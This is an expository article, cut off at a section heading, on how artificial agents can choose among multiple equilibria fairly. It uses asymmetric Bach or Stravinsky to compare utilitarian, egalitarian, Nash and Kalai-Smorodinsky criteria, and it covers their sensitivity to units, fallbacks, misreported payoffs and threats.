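# Choosing among multiple equilibria when artificial agents must coordinate fairly

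## Games with several equilibria and conflicting preferences

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, an equilibrium is a combination of choices from which nobody would want to depart alone. Many interactions have several equilibria, and often each favours someone different. The parties then face the problem of equilibrium selection. They need a way to settle on one equilibrium, and they may all lose if they settle on different ones. People manage this with customs, traffic lights or haggling. Artificial agents that trade, negotiate or share a road on behalf of different owners face the same problem, and researchers in multi-agent learning have borrowed rules for it, called selection criteria, from welfare economics and bargaining theory. Examples include choosing the equilibrium with the largest total payoff and choosing the one that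 is best for whoever does worst.

### Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

Most of the difficulty already appears in a game with two agents and two actions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses this game as a minimal example of bargaining failure. The agents want to attend a concert together. Agent 1 much prefers Bach (B), agent 2 mildly prefers Stravinsky (S), and attending alone is worth nothing to either.

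| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good an outcome is for each agent, with agent 1's listed first. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, an agent can play B, play S, or play B with some probability. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. Both agents playing B is an equilibrium because switching alone would reduce agent 1's payoff from 4 to 0 and agent 2's from 1 to 0. Both playing S is also an equilibrium, since switching alone would reduce either agent's payoff from 2 to 0.

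In a third equilibrium, the agents randomise. If agent 1 plays B with probability *p*, agent 2 expects *p* from B and 2(1 − *p*) from S, which are equal at *p* = 2/3. If agent 2 plays B with probability *q*, agent 1 expects 4*q* from B and 2(1 − *q*) from S, which are equal at *q* = 1/3. At those probabilities, neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. But they mismatch with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and their expected payoffs are only 4/3 and 2/3. Both would do better at either B,B or S,S. Agent 1 could guarantee itself 4/3 even against a hostile partner, by playing B a third of the time, and agent 2 could guarantee itself 2/3. Each agent therefore gets only this guaranteed amount, called its security value, and gains nothing from their common interest in matching.

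In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) finds the same 5/9 in the textbook version of the game, where the good equilibria have payoffs (2,1) and (1,2), and therefore warns machine learning researchers that "the algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium" is not a claim about performance.

The mixed equilibrium is easy to discard. Choosing between the other two is harder because both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. Moving from S,S to B,B raises agent 1's payoff by two and lowers agent 2's by one. Ranking them requires weighing the agents' payoffs against each other, which a welfare function does by combining them into a single score. B,B scores higher if the function adds the payoffs (5 to 4), but S,S scores higher if it takes the smaller of the two (2 to 1).

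### Shared signals and turn-taking

In the mixed equilibrium, each agent randomizes independently, as if flipping a private coin. The agents can do much better if they both see the same coin. If each flips its own fair coin, their choices match half the time, for expected payoffs of 1.5 and 0.75. If both see one fair coin and choose B on heads and S on tails, their choices always match, and the expected payoffs double to 3 and 1.5.

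A traffic light lets two drivers share a crossing fairly without colliding. In the teaching example in *Correlated Equilibria* (Roth, 2025), a driver gets 1 for crossing while the other waits, 0 for waiting, and −100 if both go. In each of the two equilibria without randomisation, the same driver always waits. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 100/101 and expects a payoff of zero, and they still crash about once in ten thousand encounters. Ideally, each driver would cross half the time and the two would never cross together. Independent choices cannot produce this pattern, because if each driver sometimes goes, both will sometimes go at once. With a traffic light, a driver who sees red knows that the other sees green, so stopping is the best response even without police.

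This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions, drawn by a shared signal, from which no agent gains by disobeying its recommendation. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, note that no mediator appears explicitly in his original formulation, where the players simply observe related events in the outside world. The now standard version has a mediator who draws a joint action from a distribution *p* and privately recommends to each agent its own part. Write *u*ᵢ for agent *i*'s payoff and *a*₋ᵢ for what the others do. Then for every agent *i*, every recommendation *a*ᵢ and every alternative *b*ᵢ, the condition is

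Σ *p*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) · [*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) − *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

with the sum running over everything the others might do.

The inequalities are linear in *p*, so if two distributions satisfy them, any mixture of the two does too. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies them, as Farina (2024) points out in *Setting and equilibria*. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, any mixture of B,B and S,S is therefore an equilibrium, and all of these equilibria are Pareto-optimal. If a signal directs both agents to B with probability λ and to S otherwise, agent 1's expected payoff is 2 + 2λ and agent 2's is 2 − λ.

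Agents that meet many times can take turns instead of using the signal. Playing B on odd rounds and S on even rounds gives the two agents average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, while playing B in three rounds out of four gives them 3.5 and 1.25. The play in each round is an equilibrium of the single game, so neither agent gains by breaking the schedule.

A correlated equilibrium sometimes gives a higher total payoff than any mixture of Nash equilibria. In the game of chicken, Garrido-Merchán computes a total of 9.33 for the best Nash equilibrium and 10.5 for the best correlated equilibrium. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the total never exceeds the 5 of B,B, and the signal only makes the division adjustable. That arguably makes selection harder, since there is now a continuum of good equilibria where there were two. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) has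 the same structure on a larger scale. Two self-interested agents crossing a network have many joint plans that both prefer to taking their own shortest paths. They agree to draw a plan from a shared probability distribution, but they need a bargaining solution to choose the distribution. Both agents must also read the same random signal at run time, and if they have different owners, somebody has to supply a signal that both trust.

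A looser notion, the coarse correlated equilibrium, matters for learning agents because many common learning rules guarantee nothing stronger. In this version, an agent must decide whether to deviate before it sees its recommendation. Roth gives an example with three actions. Both agents get 1 if they match on A or on B, and both lose 1.1 if they match on C. If one plays A and the other plays B, both lose 1. All other combinations give 0. The signal recommends the same action to both agents, choosing A, B or C with probability one third each. Always following the signal gives an agent 0.3 on average, which is more than any fixed action would give against the same partner, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent that is told to play C knows that its partner is about to play C, and would do better with either other action. When there are two agents with two actions each, coarse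 correlated and correlated equilibria are the same.

### Three kinds of coordination problem

Stastny and colleagues define a coordination problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, none of which the agents will reach if they disagree about which one they are playing. They sort these problems by how much the agents' interests conflict.

| Game | Both play B | Both play S | Shared fair coin |
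|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

In a pure coordination game, all agents rank the equilibria the same way. They can still fail to coordinate, for example because the channel between them is noisy, but they don't need a welfare function to settle a disagreement. A bargaining problem is a game in which the agents rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently, so they agree that they should coordinate but disagree about which equilibrium to choose.

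A bargaining problem is symmetric if, for every attainable pair of payoffs (*a*, *b*), the pair (*b*, *a*) is also attainable. A fair coin settles this case, provided both agents can see it. Swapping the agents leaves the game unchanged, so any reason to favour one is an equally good reason to favour the other, and only even odds respect this. Stastny and colleagues write that all impartial welfare functions (those whose score stays the same when the agents swap places) recommend the coin. For the sum of payoffs, this holds only in a weak sense. Every mixture of (3,2) and (2,3) adds up to 5, so someone who cares only about the total would accept the coin but has no reason to prefer it to other odds.

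That argument no longer applies in the asymmetric game. The coin gives the agents 3 and 1.5. The total of 4.5 is lower than the 5 from B,B, and the worse-off agent gets 1.5 rather than the 2 it would get from S,S. The coin can still be defended on the principle of maximizing the product of payoffs, since it does so among all the mixtures, but it is now only one of several defensible choices. Exact symmetry is presumably rare outside textbooks, so the asymmetric case matters more in practice.

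Impartiality still rules out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with equilibria at (15,10) and (1,11). Agent 2 prefers (1,11), but no reasonable impartial criterion would select it, because swapping the agents' payoffs in the first equilibrium gives (10,15), which is better for both agents than (1,11). The same test rules out neither equilibrium in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, because neither (4,1) nor (1,4) is better for both agents than (2,2), and (2,2) is not better for both than either of them. Two careful people can therefore accept impartiality and Pareto-optimality and still choose differently. If each trains an agent on their own choice, the agents are in normative disagreement, meaning that they follow different but individually reasonable selection criteria, and they may fail to coordinate when they meet.

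### Learning agents

Artificial agents seldom start with a payoff table. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its strategy (its "policy") to collect more reward over time. The usual model for several such agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. At each step, all agents act at once, and their joint action and the current state determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that equilibria of these games can differ widely in efficiency, but that most research has aimed to reach some equilibrium or to bound how bad the worst one is.

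Q-values link larger tasks back to small games. An agent's Q-value for a state and a joint action is the total reward it can expect if the agents take that action now and follow their policies afterwards. In practice, the agent learns an estimate of this value. For any given state, the Q-values of all agents form a payoff table with one cell for each joint action. A much larger task may therefore contain a state whose table is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where 4 and 1 are the total rewards the two agents can expect if both choose B.

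A single learner takes the largest Q-value in a state as that state's value. In a table for two agents, no entry is the largest for both, so the algorithm needs another rule for assigning values. If the rule selects B,B, the state is worth 4 to the first agent and 1 to the second; if it selects S,S, the state is worth 2 to each. These values then affect the estimates for every state that leads there. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the designer chooses the rule, knowingly or not, and that the data do not determine it.

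Self-play, which tests agents with the partners they trained with, can hide the choice between equilibria. Suppose one laboratory's pair has learned B,B and another's has learned S,S. Both pairs look competent in self-play. In cross-play, which tests agents with partners trained separately, agent 1 from the first laboratory plays B while agent 2 from the second plays S, so the payoff is zero on every round.

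### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Nash's own argument for equilibrium seems to require game theory to single out one equilibrium, but it doesn't show how to choose one. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) reconstructs the argument by supposing that a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player and that everyone knows the theory. The recommendation must then be an equilibrium, or some player would have a reason to depart from it. Theorists have since added conditions, known as refinements, to rule out equilibria that rest on threats nobody would carry out. But according to *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), when several equilibria are strict, meaning that each player would lose by deviating alone, all of them pass every established refinement test. B,B and S,S are both strict, so these tests cannot decide between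 them.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out in 1988 to build a theory that selects exactly one equilibrium in every game. Their two main ideas, payoff dominance and risk dominance, are easiest to see in the stag hunt. In van Damme's version, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag and 2 each if both go for hare. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Both-stag is payoff-dominant because both hunters get more than they do in the other equilibrium, both-hare. But going for the stag is a hunter's best choice only if the hunter is at least two-thirds sure that the partner will do the same. Risk dominance accounts for this risk by comparing what each player would lose by deviating alone from each equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses is larger. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for both-stag and 2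 × 2 = 4 for both-hare, so both-hare is risk-dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. Van Damme does not find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi reversed the order in 1995. There is a good case for the reversal. Van Damme and Carlsson ask whether you would take a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger takes a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. They expect many people to hesitate even after talking to the stranger, and they note that subjects in laboratory experiments frequently miss the equilibrium that is better for all. They also showed that in two-player games of this kind, players who observe the payoffs with a slight error end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, because each has to worry about what the other saw and what the other fears in turn.

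Risk aversion can also push learning agents toward the safer equilibrium. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents with adjustable risk aversion played a stag hunt over many steps. In self-play, the less risk-averse teams hunted stag and got returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and got returns near 20. When noise disturbed the partner's behaviour, the stag teams' returns dropped sharply, but the hare teams kept most of their smaller returns. The paper calls hare risk-dominant, but the products of losses are equal on its one-step payoffs. Hare is still the safe choice because it yields 2 whatever the partner does. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when the payoff-dominant equilibrium differs from the safer one, large populations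 end up at the payoff-dominant one if their agents are sufficiently risk-seeking and at the safer one if they are sufficiently risk-averse.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects an equilibrium in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Payoff dominance does not apply because neither equilibrium is better for both agents. The agents' losses from deviating are 4 and 1 at B,B, and 2 and 2 at S,S, so both products are 4 and risk dominance gives a tie. Raising agent 1's payoff at B,B to 4.1 would make B,B risk-dominant, but only because agent 1 would have slightly more to lose from a mismatch, and it would be odd to call that a reason of fairness.

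The products of losses resemble the Nash bargaining solution, a fairness criterion that multiplies the agents' gains over what they get if they fail to agree. In this game, the losses and gains give the same products because a mismatch pays zero. In the stag hunt, if failure to agree counts as zero, the product of gains favours stag by 16 to 4, whereas the product of losses favoured hare.

More generally, risk dominance depends only on the players' best replies, so it ignores anything an agent receives regardless of its own action. Suppose agent 2 gets a bonus of 3 whenever agent 1 plays S. The bonus doesn't change agent 2's best replies, so risk dominance still gives a tie. But the payoffs at S,S are now (2,5), which total 7, compared with 5 at B,B, so anyone choosing by the sum of payoffs would switch from Bach to Stravinsky.

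## The criteria defined and applied to one game

Stastny and colleagues adapt four selection criteria from economics to learning agents, including the sum of payoffs and the product of gains. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the four criteria select three different outcomes. Some of the choices also depend on the units the designer used for the payoffs, or on what happens if the agents fail to agree.

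### Four formulas

Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the agents' expected payoffs in some outcome, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be their payoffs if they fail to agree (the disagreement point). Agent 1's gain is *u*₁ − *d*₁. Let *b*₁ be the largest payoff agent 1 could get in any outcome that gives agent 2 at least *d*₂, and define *b*₂ likewise.

- The utilitarian criterion maximises *u*₁ + *u*₂.
- The egalitarian criterion maximises the smaller of *u*₁ − *d*₁ and *u*₂ − *d*₂.
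- The Nash bargaining solution maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which (*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂).

The first formula omits the disagreement point because subtracting it would lower every outcome's score by the same amount. Many people also omit it from the egalitarian formula, which amounts to setting it at (0,0). Stastny and colleagues apply the egalitarian criterion only to Pareto-optimal outcomes, since otherwise (2,2) and (2,5) would tie. The Nash formula applies only to outcomes in which neither agent gets less than its disagreement payoff, because two losses would also multiply to a positive number.

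Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product from a short list of conditions that a fair bargain should satisfy. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived their solution from a different list. With two agents, their solution applies the egalitarian criterion to each agent's gain as a fraction of the most that agent could gain, so it maximises the smaller fraction.

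### Results in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky

As before, a shared signal that picks Bach with probability *p* and Stravinsky otherwise gives the agents expected payoffs of (2 + 2*p*, 2 − *p*). The disagreement point is (0,0), the result of a mismatch.

The sum of the expected payoffs is 4 + *p*, which is largest at *p* = 1, so the utilitarian criterion selects B,B with payoffs (4,1). Agent 2 never gets more than agent 1, so the smaller expected payoff is 2 − *p*. This is largest at *p* = 0, so the egalitarian criterion selects S,S with payoffs (2,2). The product of the expected payoffs is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*) = 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*². It is largest at *p* = 1/2, where its slope, 2 − 4*p*, is zero, so the Nash solution is a fair coin flip between B,B and S,S, with expected payoffs (3,1.5).

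The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both agents the same fraction of their best possible payoffs, which are 4 and 2. The fractions are (2 + 2*p*)/4 and (2 − *p*)/2, which are equal at *p* = 1/2. Each agent then gets three quarters of its best possible payoff, so the payoffs are again (3, 1.5).

| | S,S (*p* = 0) | Fair coin (*p* = 1/2) | B,B (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 | 4, 1 |
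| Sum | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Smaller payoff | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Product | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Smaller fraction of best payoff | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The last two criteria depend on the shared signal (or on taking turns). If the agents have to choose B,B or S,S once and for all, the products tie at 4 and the smaller fractions tie at 1/2, so neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion distinguishes between the two outcomes. Nash assumes from the start that the bargainers can agree on any probability mixture of the available outcomes, and he remarks that a fair bargain might let chance decide who gains.

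The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree in this game only by coincidence. They differ in Nash's example, in which Bill and Jack barter a few possessions without money. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the values Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

The other criteria would change this trade. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so a utilitarian would let Bill keep it, which raises the total gain from 17 to 18. Several trades tie at 18 because Bill and Jack value the whip, the bat and Jack's hat equally. An egalitarian would keep the original trade but let Jack keep the knife with probability 7/8, so that each expects to gain 6.75. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky criterion, Jack keeps the knife with a probability of about 14%. Bill then expects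 to gain 11.2 out of a possible 18 and Jack 5.3 out of a possible 8.5, which is about 62% for each.

### Changing the units

Suppose agent 2's designer had written all of agent 2's payoffs three times as large. B,B now gives (4,3) and S,S gives (2,6). Agent 2's preferences are the same as before, in the sense that it would accept the same gambles. But the sum is now 8 − *p*, so the utilitarian criterion switches from B,B to S,S. The egalitarian criterion moves from S,S toward B,B, to *p* = 0.8, where the payoffs 2 + 2*p* and 6 − 3*p* both equal 3.6 in the new units. Without a shared signal, the utilitarian criterion would select S,S and the egalitarian criterion B,B, the reverse of their original selections.

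Tripling agent 2's payoffs leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions at *p* = 1/2. Every Nash product triples, so the same *p* still gives the largest one. In agent 2's Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction, the numerator and denominator both triple, so the fraction doesn't change. Garrido-Merchán mistakenly lists Kalai-Smorodinsky as sensitive to scale.

More generally, we can multiply agent 2's payoffs by a factor *k*. The utilitarian criterion selects B,B if *k* is below 2 and S,S if it is above 2. The egalitarian criterion selects S,S up to *k* = 1, then shifts gradually toward B,B, which it reaches at *k* = 4. At *k* = 2, the payoffs are (4,2) and (2,4), so the bargaining problem is symmetric. The egalitarian criterion then selects the fair coin, and the utilitarian criterion is indifferent between all the mixtures. The original game's asymmetry, measured from (0,0), therefore comes entirely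 from the units. Someone who regards the units as meaningless will toss a coin, but someone who thinks that agent 1's 4 in the original game really is twice as much as agent 2's 2 has a reason to do something else.

Whether it is twice as much depends on where the numbers come from. In the utility theory Nash uses, the numbers describe one person's choices between gambles. If a function *u* describes these choices, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*. Setting the disagreement payoff to zero fixes *b*, but *a* can still be chosen separately for each person. In this theory, then, it is meaningless to say that agent 1 gains more from Bach than agent 2 loses. Adding payoffs, or calling one agent worse off, requires an exchange rate between the agents' utilities. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) distinguishes two purposes for such a rate, finding the largest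 total and sharing a gain equitably.

Sometimes the two agents' payoffs have a natural exchange rate. If both are minutes of delay for comparable passengers, adding them makes sense, and a criterion that ignores units discards relevant information. Suppose agent 2's stakes really triple because it now carries three passengers instead of one. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would still select the same coin toss. Whether they should is a moral question about comparing welfare, and the formulas don't settle it.

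Reward functions in reinforcement learning usually have no such rate. Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best for it, so developers can choose the scale for convenience, and they often rescale rewards to keep training stable. Suppose two delivery companies have agents that share a road, and one company gives its agent 1 point per parcel while the other gives 100. A utilitarian criterion applied to the raw rewards would sacrifice up to 99 of the first company's parcels for one of the second's. An egalitarian criterion would do roughly the reverse, because the first agent's smaller rewards would always make it look worse off.

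The obvious remedy is to rescale every agent's payoffs to a common scale, for example with 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the agent's best possible payoff. The egalitarian criterion then becomes Kalai-Smorodinsky, and the utilitarian criterion becomes relative utilitarianism, which adds the rescaled payoffs. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, these add up to 1.5 at B,B, at S,S and everywhere in between, so relative utilitarianism is indifferent among them. Rescaling also makes the result depend on each agent's best possible payoff, even if the agents never reach the outcome that provides it.

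### Choosing the disagreement point

So far, failing to agree has meant a mismatch and a payoff of zero. It could instead mean that the agents get their security values, 4/3 and 2/3, which are also their payoffs if both play safe.

The utilitarian choice is still B,B. Under the egalitarian criterion, the gains to compare are now 2/3 + 2*p* and 4/3 − *p*, which are equal at *p* = 2/9. Each agent then gains 10/9, for payoffs of about (2.44, 1.78). Agent 1 does better than before because it has the higher guarantee.

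The Nash solution does not move. The product is (2/3 + 2*p*)(4/3 − *p*) = 8/9 + 2*p* − 2*p*², which is again largest at *p* = 1/2. For a general disagreement point in this game, the Nash solution is

*p* = 1/2 + (*d*₁ − 2*d*₂)/4,

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The 2 comes from the rate at which the agents trade payoffs along the line from S,S to B,B, where agent 1 gains two units for every unit that agent 2 loses. Security values of 4/3 and 2/3 happen to stand in the same ratio, so they cancel. Kalai-Smorodinsky also stays at 1/2, where each agent now gets 5/8 of its largest possible gain.

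A better fallback for one side usually moves the Nash solution. In the symmetric bargaining problem, with payoffs (3,2) at B,B and (2,3) at S,S, a disagreement point of (0,0) leads to the fair coin. If agent 1 could instead enjoy an evening at home by the radio, worth 1, while agent 2 still got nothing, the product of their gains would be (1 + *p*)(3 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of B,B. This product rises until *p* = 1, so the Nash solution is B,B, where each agent gains 2 over its fallback. Agent 1 then goes to the concert it prefers every time, even though it never uses its fallback. Kalai-Smorodinsky moves only part of the way, to *p* = 0.6.

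The utilitarian criterion avoids this dependence, but it may select an outcome that an agent would refuse. If agent 2 in the asymmetric game could get 1.5 by staying at home, it would not accept the 1 it gets at B,B. A designer can require that no agent get less than its fallback, which limits *p* to at most 1/2. The utilitarian criterion then selects the fair coin, so its result also depends on the fallback.

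There is no neutral way to pick the fallback, and Garrido-Merchán observes that designers must specify it but usually leave it implicit. The zero payoff is suitable if both agents insist on their favourite concert, and the security values are suitable if both play safe. A model of the negotiation can help designers choose. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) describe a model in which two players take turns making proposals and every rejection carries a small risk that talks end for good. As that risk shrinks, the agreement approaches the Nash solution. The relevant fallback in this model is what the players get once talks have ended, which may be quite different from what they get while they are still negotiating.

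### What the criteria rule out together

In the game with equilibria at (15,10) and (1,11) and a disagreement point of (0,0), none of the criteria selects (1,11) outright. The equilibrium at (15,10) has the larger sum (25 versus 12), the larger minimum payoff (10 versus 1) and the larger product (150 versus 11).

If the agents use a lottery that selects (1,11) with probability *q* and (15,10) otherwise, their expected payoffs are (15 − 14*q*, 10 + *q*). The utilitarian and Nash criteria still set *q* to zero. The egalitarian criterion sets *q* to 1/3, where each agent expects 10.33. Many people will consider this a poor trade, since agent 1 gives up 4.67 so that agent 2 can gain 0.33. Kalai-Smorodinsky sets *q* to about 9%, which gives each agent the same fraction of its highest possible payoff (15 for agent 1 and 11 for agent 2).

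The agreement also depends on using the payoffs as given. If agent 2's payoffs are multiplied by 15, the utilitarian criterion selects (1,11), with a total of 166 against 165 for (15,10). If they are instead divided by 20, the egalitarian criterion selects (1,11) outright, because agent 2 is now worse off than agent 1 in both equilibria. Neither change affects the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, but a change of fallback does. If agent 2 could get 10 without agent 1's help, (15,10) would offer agent 2 no gain. The Nash solution would then put a weight of 15/28 on (1,11), and the egalitarian criterion would select (1,11) outright.

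### Misreporting payoffs

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the payoffs. Nash assumes that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Stastny and colleagues also give each agent the other's reward function, but warn that this may be unrealistic because people have reasons to hide what they want.

The sensitivity to units gives owners a reason to lie. Under the utilitarian criterion, agent 2's owner can triple its reported payoffs and move the outcome from B,B to S,S, which raises agent 2's true payoff from 1 to 2. Agent 1's owner can respond by reporting ten times its true payoffs, and the formula puts no limit on how far either owner can exaggerate. The egalitarian criterion rewards understatement instead. If agent 1's owner reports a quarter of its true payoffs, B,B looks like (1,1) and S,S looks like (0.5,2), so the criterion selects B,B and agent 1 gets 4 instead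 of 2.

An owner can exaggerate an agent's rewards without making a false statement. Tripling the rewards leaves the agent's best policy unchanged, so the owner can train the agent on the tripled rewards and report those. An inspector who read the reward function would find the same numbers the owner had reported.

Under Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, an agent gains nothing by rescaling its payoffs, but it can gain by misstating how much it prefers one outcome to another. Suppose agent 2 claims that Bach is worth nothing to it, so that B,B appears as (4,0). The Nash product is then (2 + 2*p*)(2 − 2*p*), which is largest at *p* = 0. Agent 2 gets its favourite concert every time, and its true payoff is 2 instead of 1.5. The same lie moves Kalai-Smorodinsky only to *p* = 1/3, where agent 2's true payoff is 1.67. Agent 1 can gain in the same way by claiming that Stravinsky is worth nothing to it.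 If both agents tell these lies, both solutions return to the fair coin.

The online essay *Lying in negotiations* argues that players can exploit any bargaining solution that depends only on the two parties' utilities and on what happens if they fail to agree. A player who knows the other's utilities can work out which outcome the solution would produce for each set of preferences it might claim to have, then claim the preferences that lead to the outcome it likes best. The argument requires one side to know the other's preferences while its own remain hidden. That is a strong assumption, but it may fairly describe a negotiation in which only one company has published its reward function.

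The choice of bargaining solution may matter less when agents lie strategically, because Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarianism, which treat honest agents differently, can all lead dishonest ones to the same division. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two agents who divide several goods by reporting utility functions, which a bargaining solution takes at face value. For a class of solutions that includes both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky, he showed that a market outcome is always an equilibrium of the reporting game. This outcome is roughly the division that would result if both agents had the same budget and bought the goods at market prices, given their true preferences. Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, proved the same for relative utilitarianism with any number of agents, and gave conditions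 under which this is the only equilibrium outcome without randomisation.

### Threats

If a criterion depends on the disagreement point, an agent can also profit by making disagreement worse for the other side. Nash's 1950 model excludes this by assuming that neither party can affect the other's well-being without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) drops this assumption and extends the theory to threats.

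Kuhn and colleagues describe the model in two stages. Each player first commits to a threat, the strategy they will carry out if talks fail. The two threats played against each other determine the disagreement point. The players then bargain, and the outcome is the Nash solution for that disagreement point. Because every Nash solution is Pareto-optimal, a change of threat that helps one player must hurt the other. The first stage is therefore a game of pure conflict, in which each player has an optimal threat.

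In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose agent 1 threatens to play B with probability *x* and agent 2 threatens to play B with probability *y*. Substituting the resulting disagreement payoffs into the earlier formula gives *p* = (*x* + *y*)/2. Agent 1 wants a high *p*, so it should threaten to always play Bach, while agent 2 wants a low *p* and should threaten to always play Stravinsky. The disagreement point is then (0,0), and the solution is still the fair coin.

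Threats do more when an agent has a way to cause harm. Give agent 2 a third action that costs agent 1 two units and agent 2 half a unit, so that the payoffs are (−2, −0.5) whatever agent 1 does. Agent 2 would never choose this action for its own sake. But threatening it moves the Nash solution from *p* = 1/2 to *p* = 1/4, and agent 2's payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75. In this game, a threat pays whenever it would cost agent 1 more than twice what it would cost agent 2. Kalai-Smorodinsky rewards the same threat less, moving only to *p* = 5/11. Under the egalitarian criterion, *p* = (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/3 when this lies between 0 and 1, so an agent can improve its position with any threat that would hurt the other more than itself. (Agent 2 has no use for one at a disagreement point of (0,0), where it already gets its favourite outcome.)

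Under the utilitarian criterion, an agent gains nothing by making threats unless the designer also requires that no agent end up below its fallback. With that requirement, an agent may try to lower the other's fallback so that the other will accept a worse deal.

Nash noted that a threat works only if something compels the player to carry it out, because a player whose threat has failed would rather not. His theory relies on an umpire who enforces commitments. Software could conceivably make threats binding without an umpire, if an owner deploys an agent that cannot back down and lets the other side verify this. If both owners do this, a failure to agree leaves both worse off than it would have without threats. The pseudonymous writer Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, looks for fallback points that reward threats less, and presents the problem as open.

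### The criteria compared

The chosen outcomes and payoffs in this table are for asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with a disagreement point of (0,0).

| Criterion | Chosen outcome | Total | Minimum | Sensitivity to units | Sensitivity to fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | B,B: (4, 1) | 5 | 1 | Yes; S,S if agent 2's payoffs triple | None, unless an agent can refuse |
| Egalitarian | S,S: (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | Yes; *p* = 0.8 if agent 2's payoffs triple | Yes; *p* = 2/9 at the security values |
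| Nash | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | None | Yes, though not at the security values |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Fair coin: (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | None | Yes, though not at the security values |

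## Arguments for maximising the total and for protecting the worst-off

In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the utilitarian criterion selects B,B with payoffs (4,1), and the egalitarian criterion selects S,S with payoffs (2,2). The best-known arguments for the two criteria come from a dispute between John Harsanyi, the economist who worked on risk dominance with Selten, and the philosopher John Rawls. Both thought a fair rule is one people would choose without knowing whose place they would occupy, but they disagreed about which rule that would be.

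### An equal chance of being either agent

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone who must choose between two social systems and has an equal chance of ending up in each person's place. A rational chooser maximises expected utility by picking the system with the higher average utility, which also has the higher total if both systems have the same number of people. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, someone with an even chance of being either agent would expect 2.5 from B,B and 2 from S,S, and so would choose B,B.

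The chooser must imagine having the other person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi writes that to judge whether a diet rich in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, we have to consider how much they like fish, not how much we do. He thinks comparisons between people make sense because the same basic psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, so if he had your biology and life history, he would presumably have your utility function.

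That justification doesn't extend to reward functions, whose scales developers choose for convenience. A designer who wants to use Harsanyi's argument has to compare how much the agents' owners would gain.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

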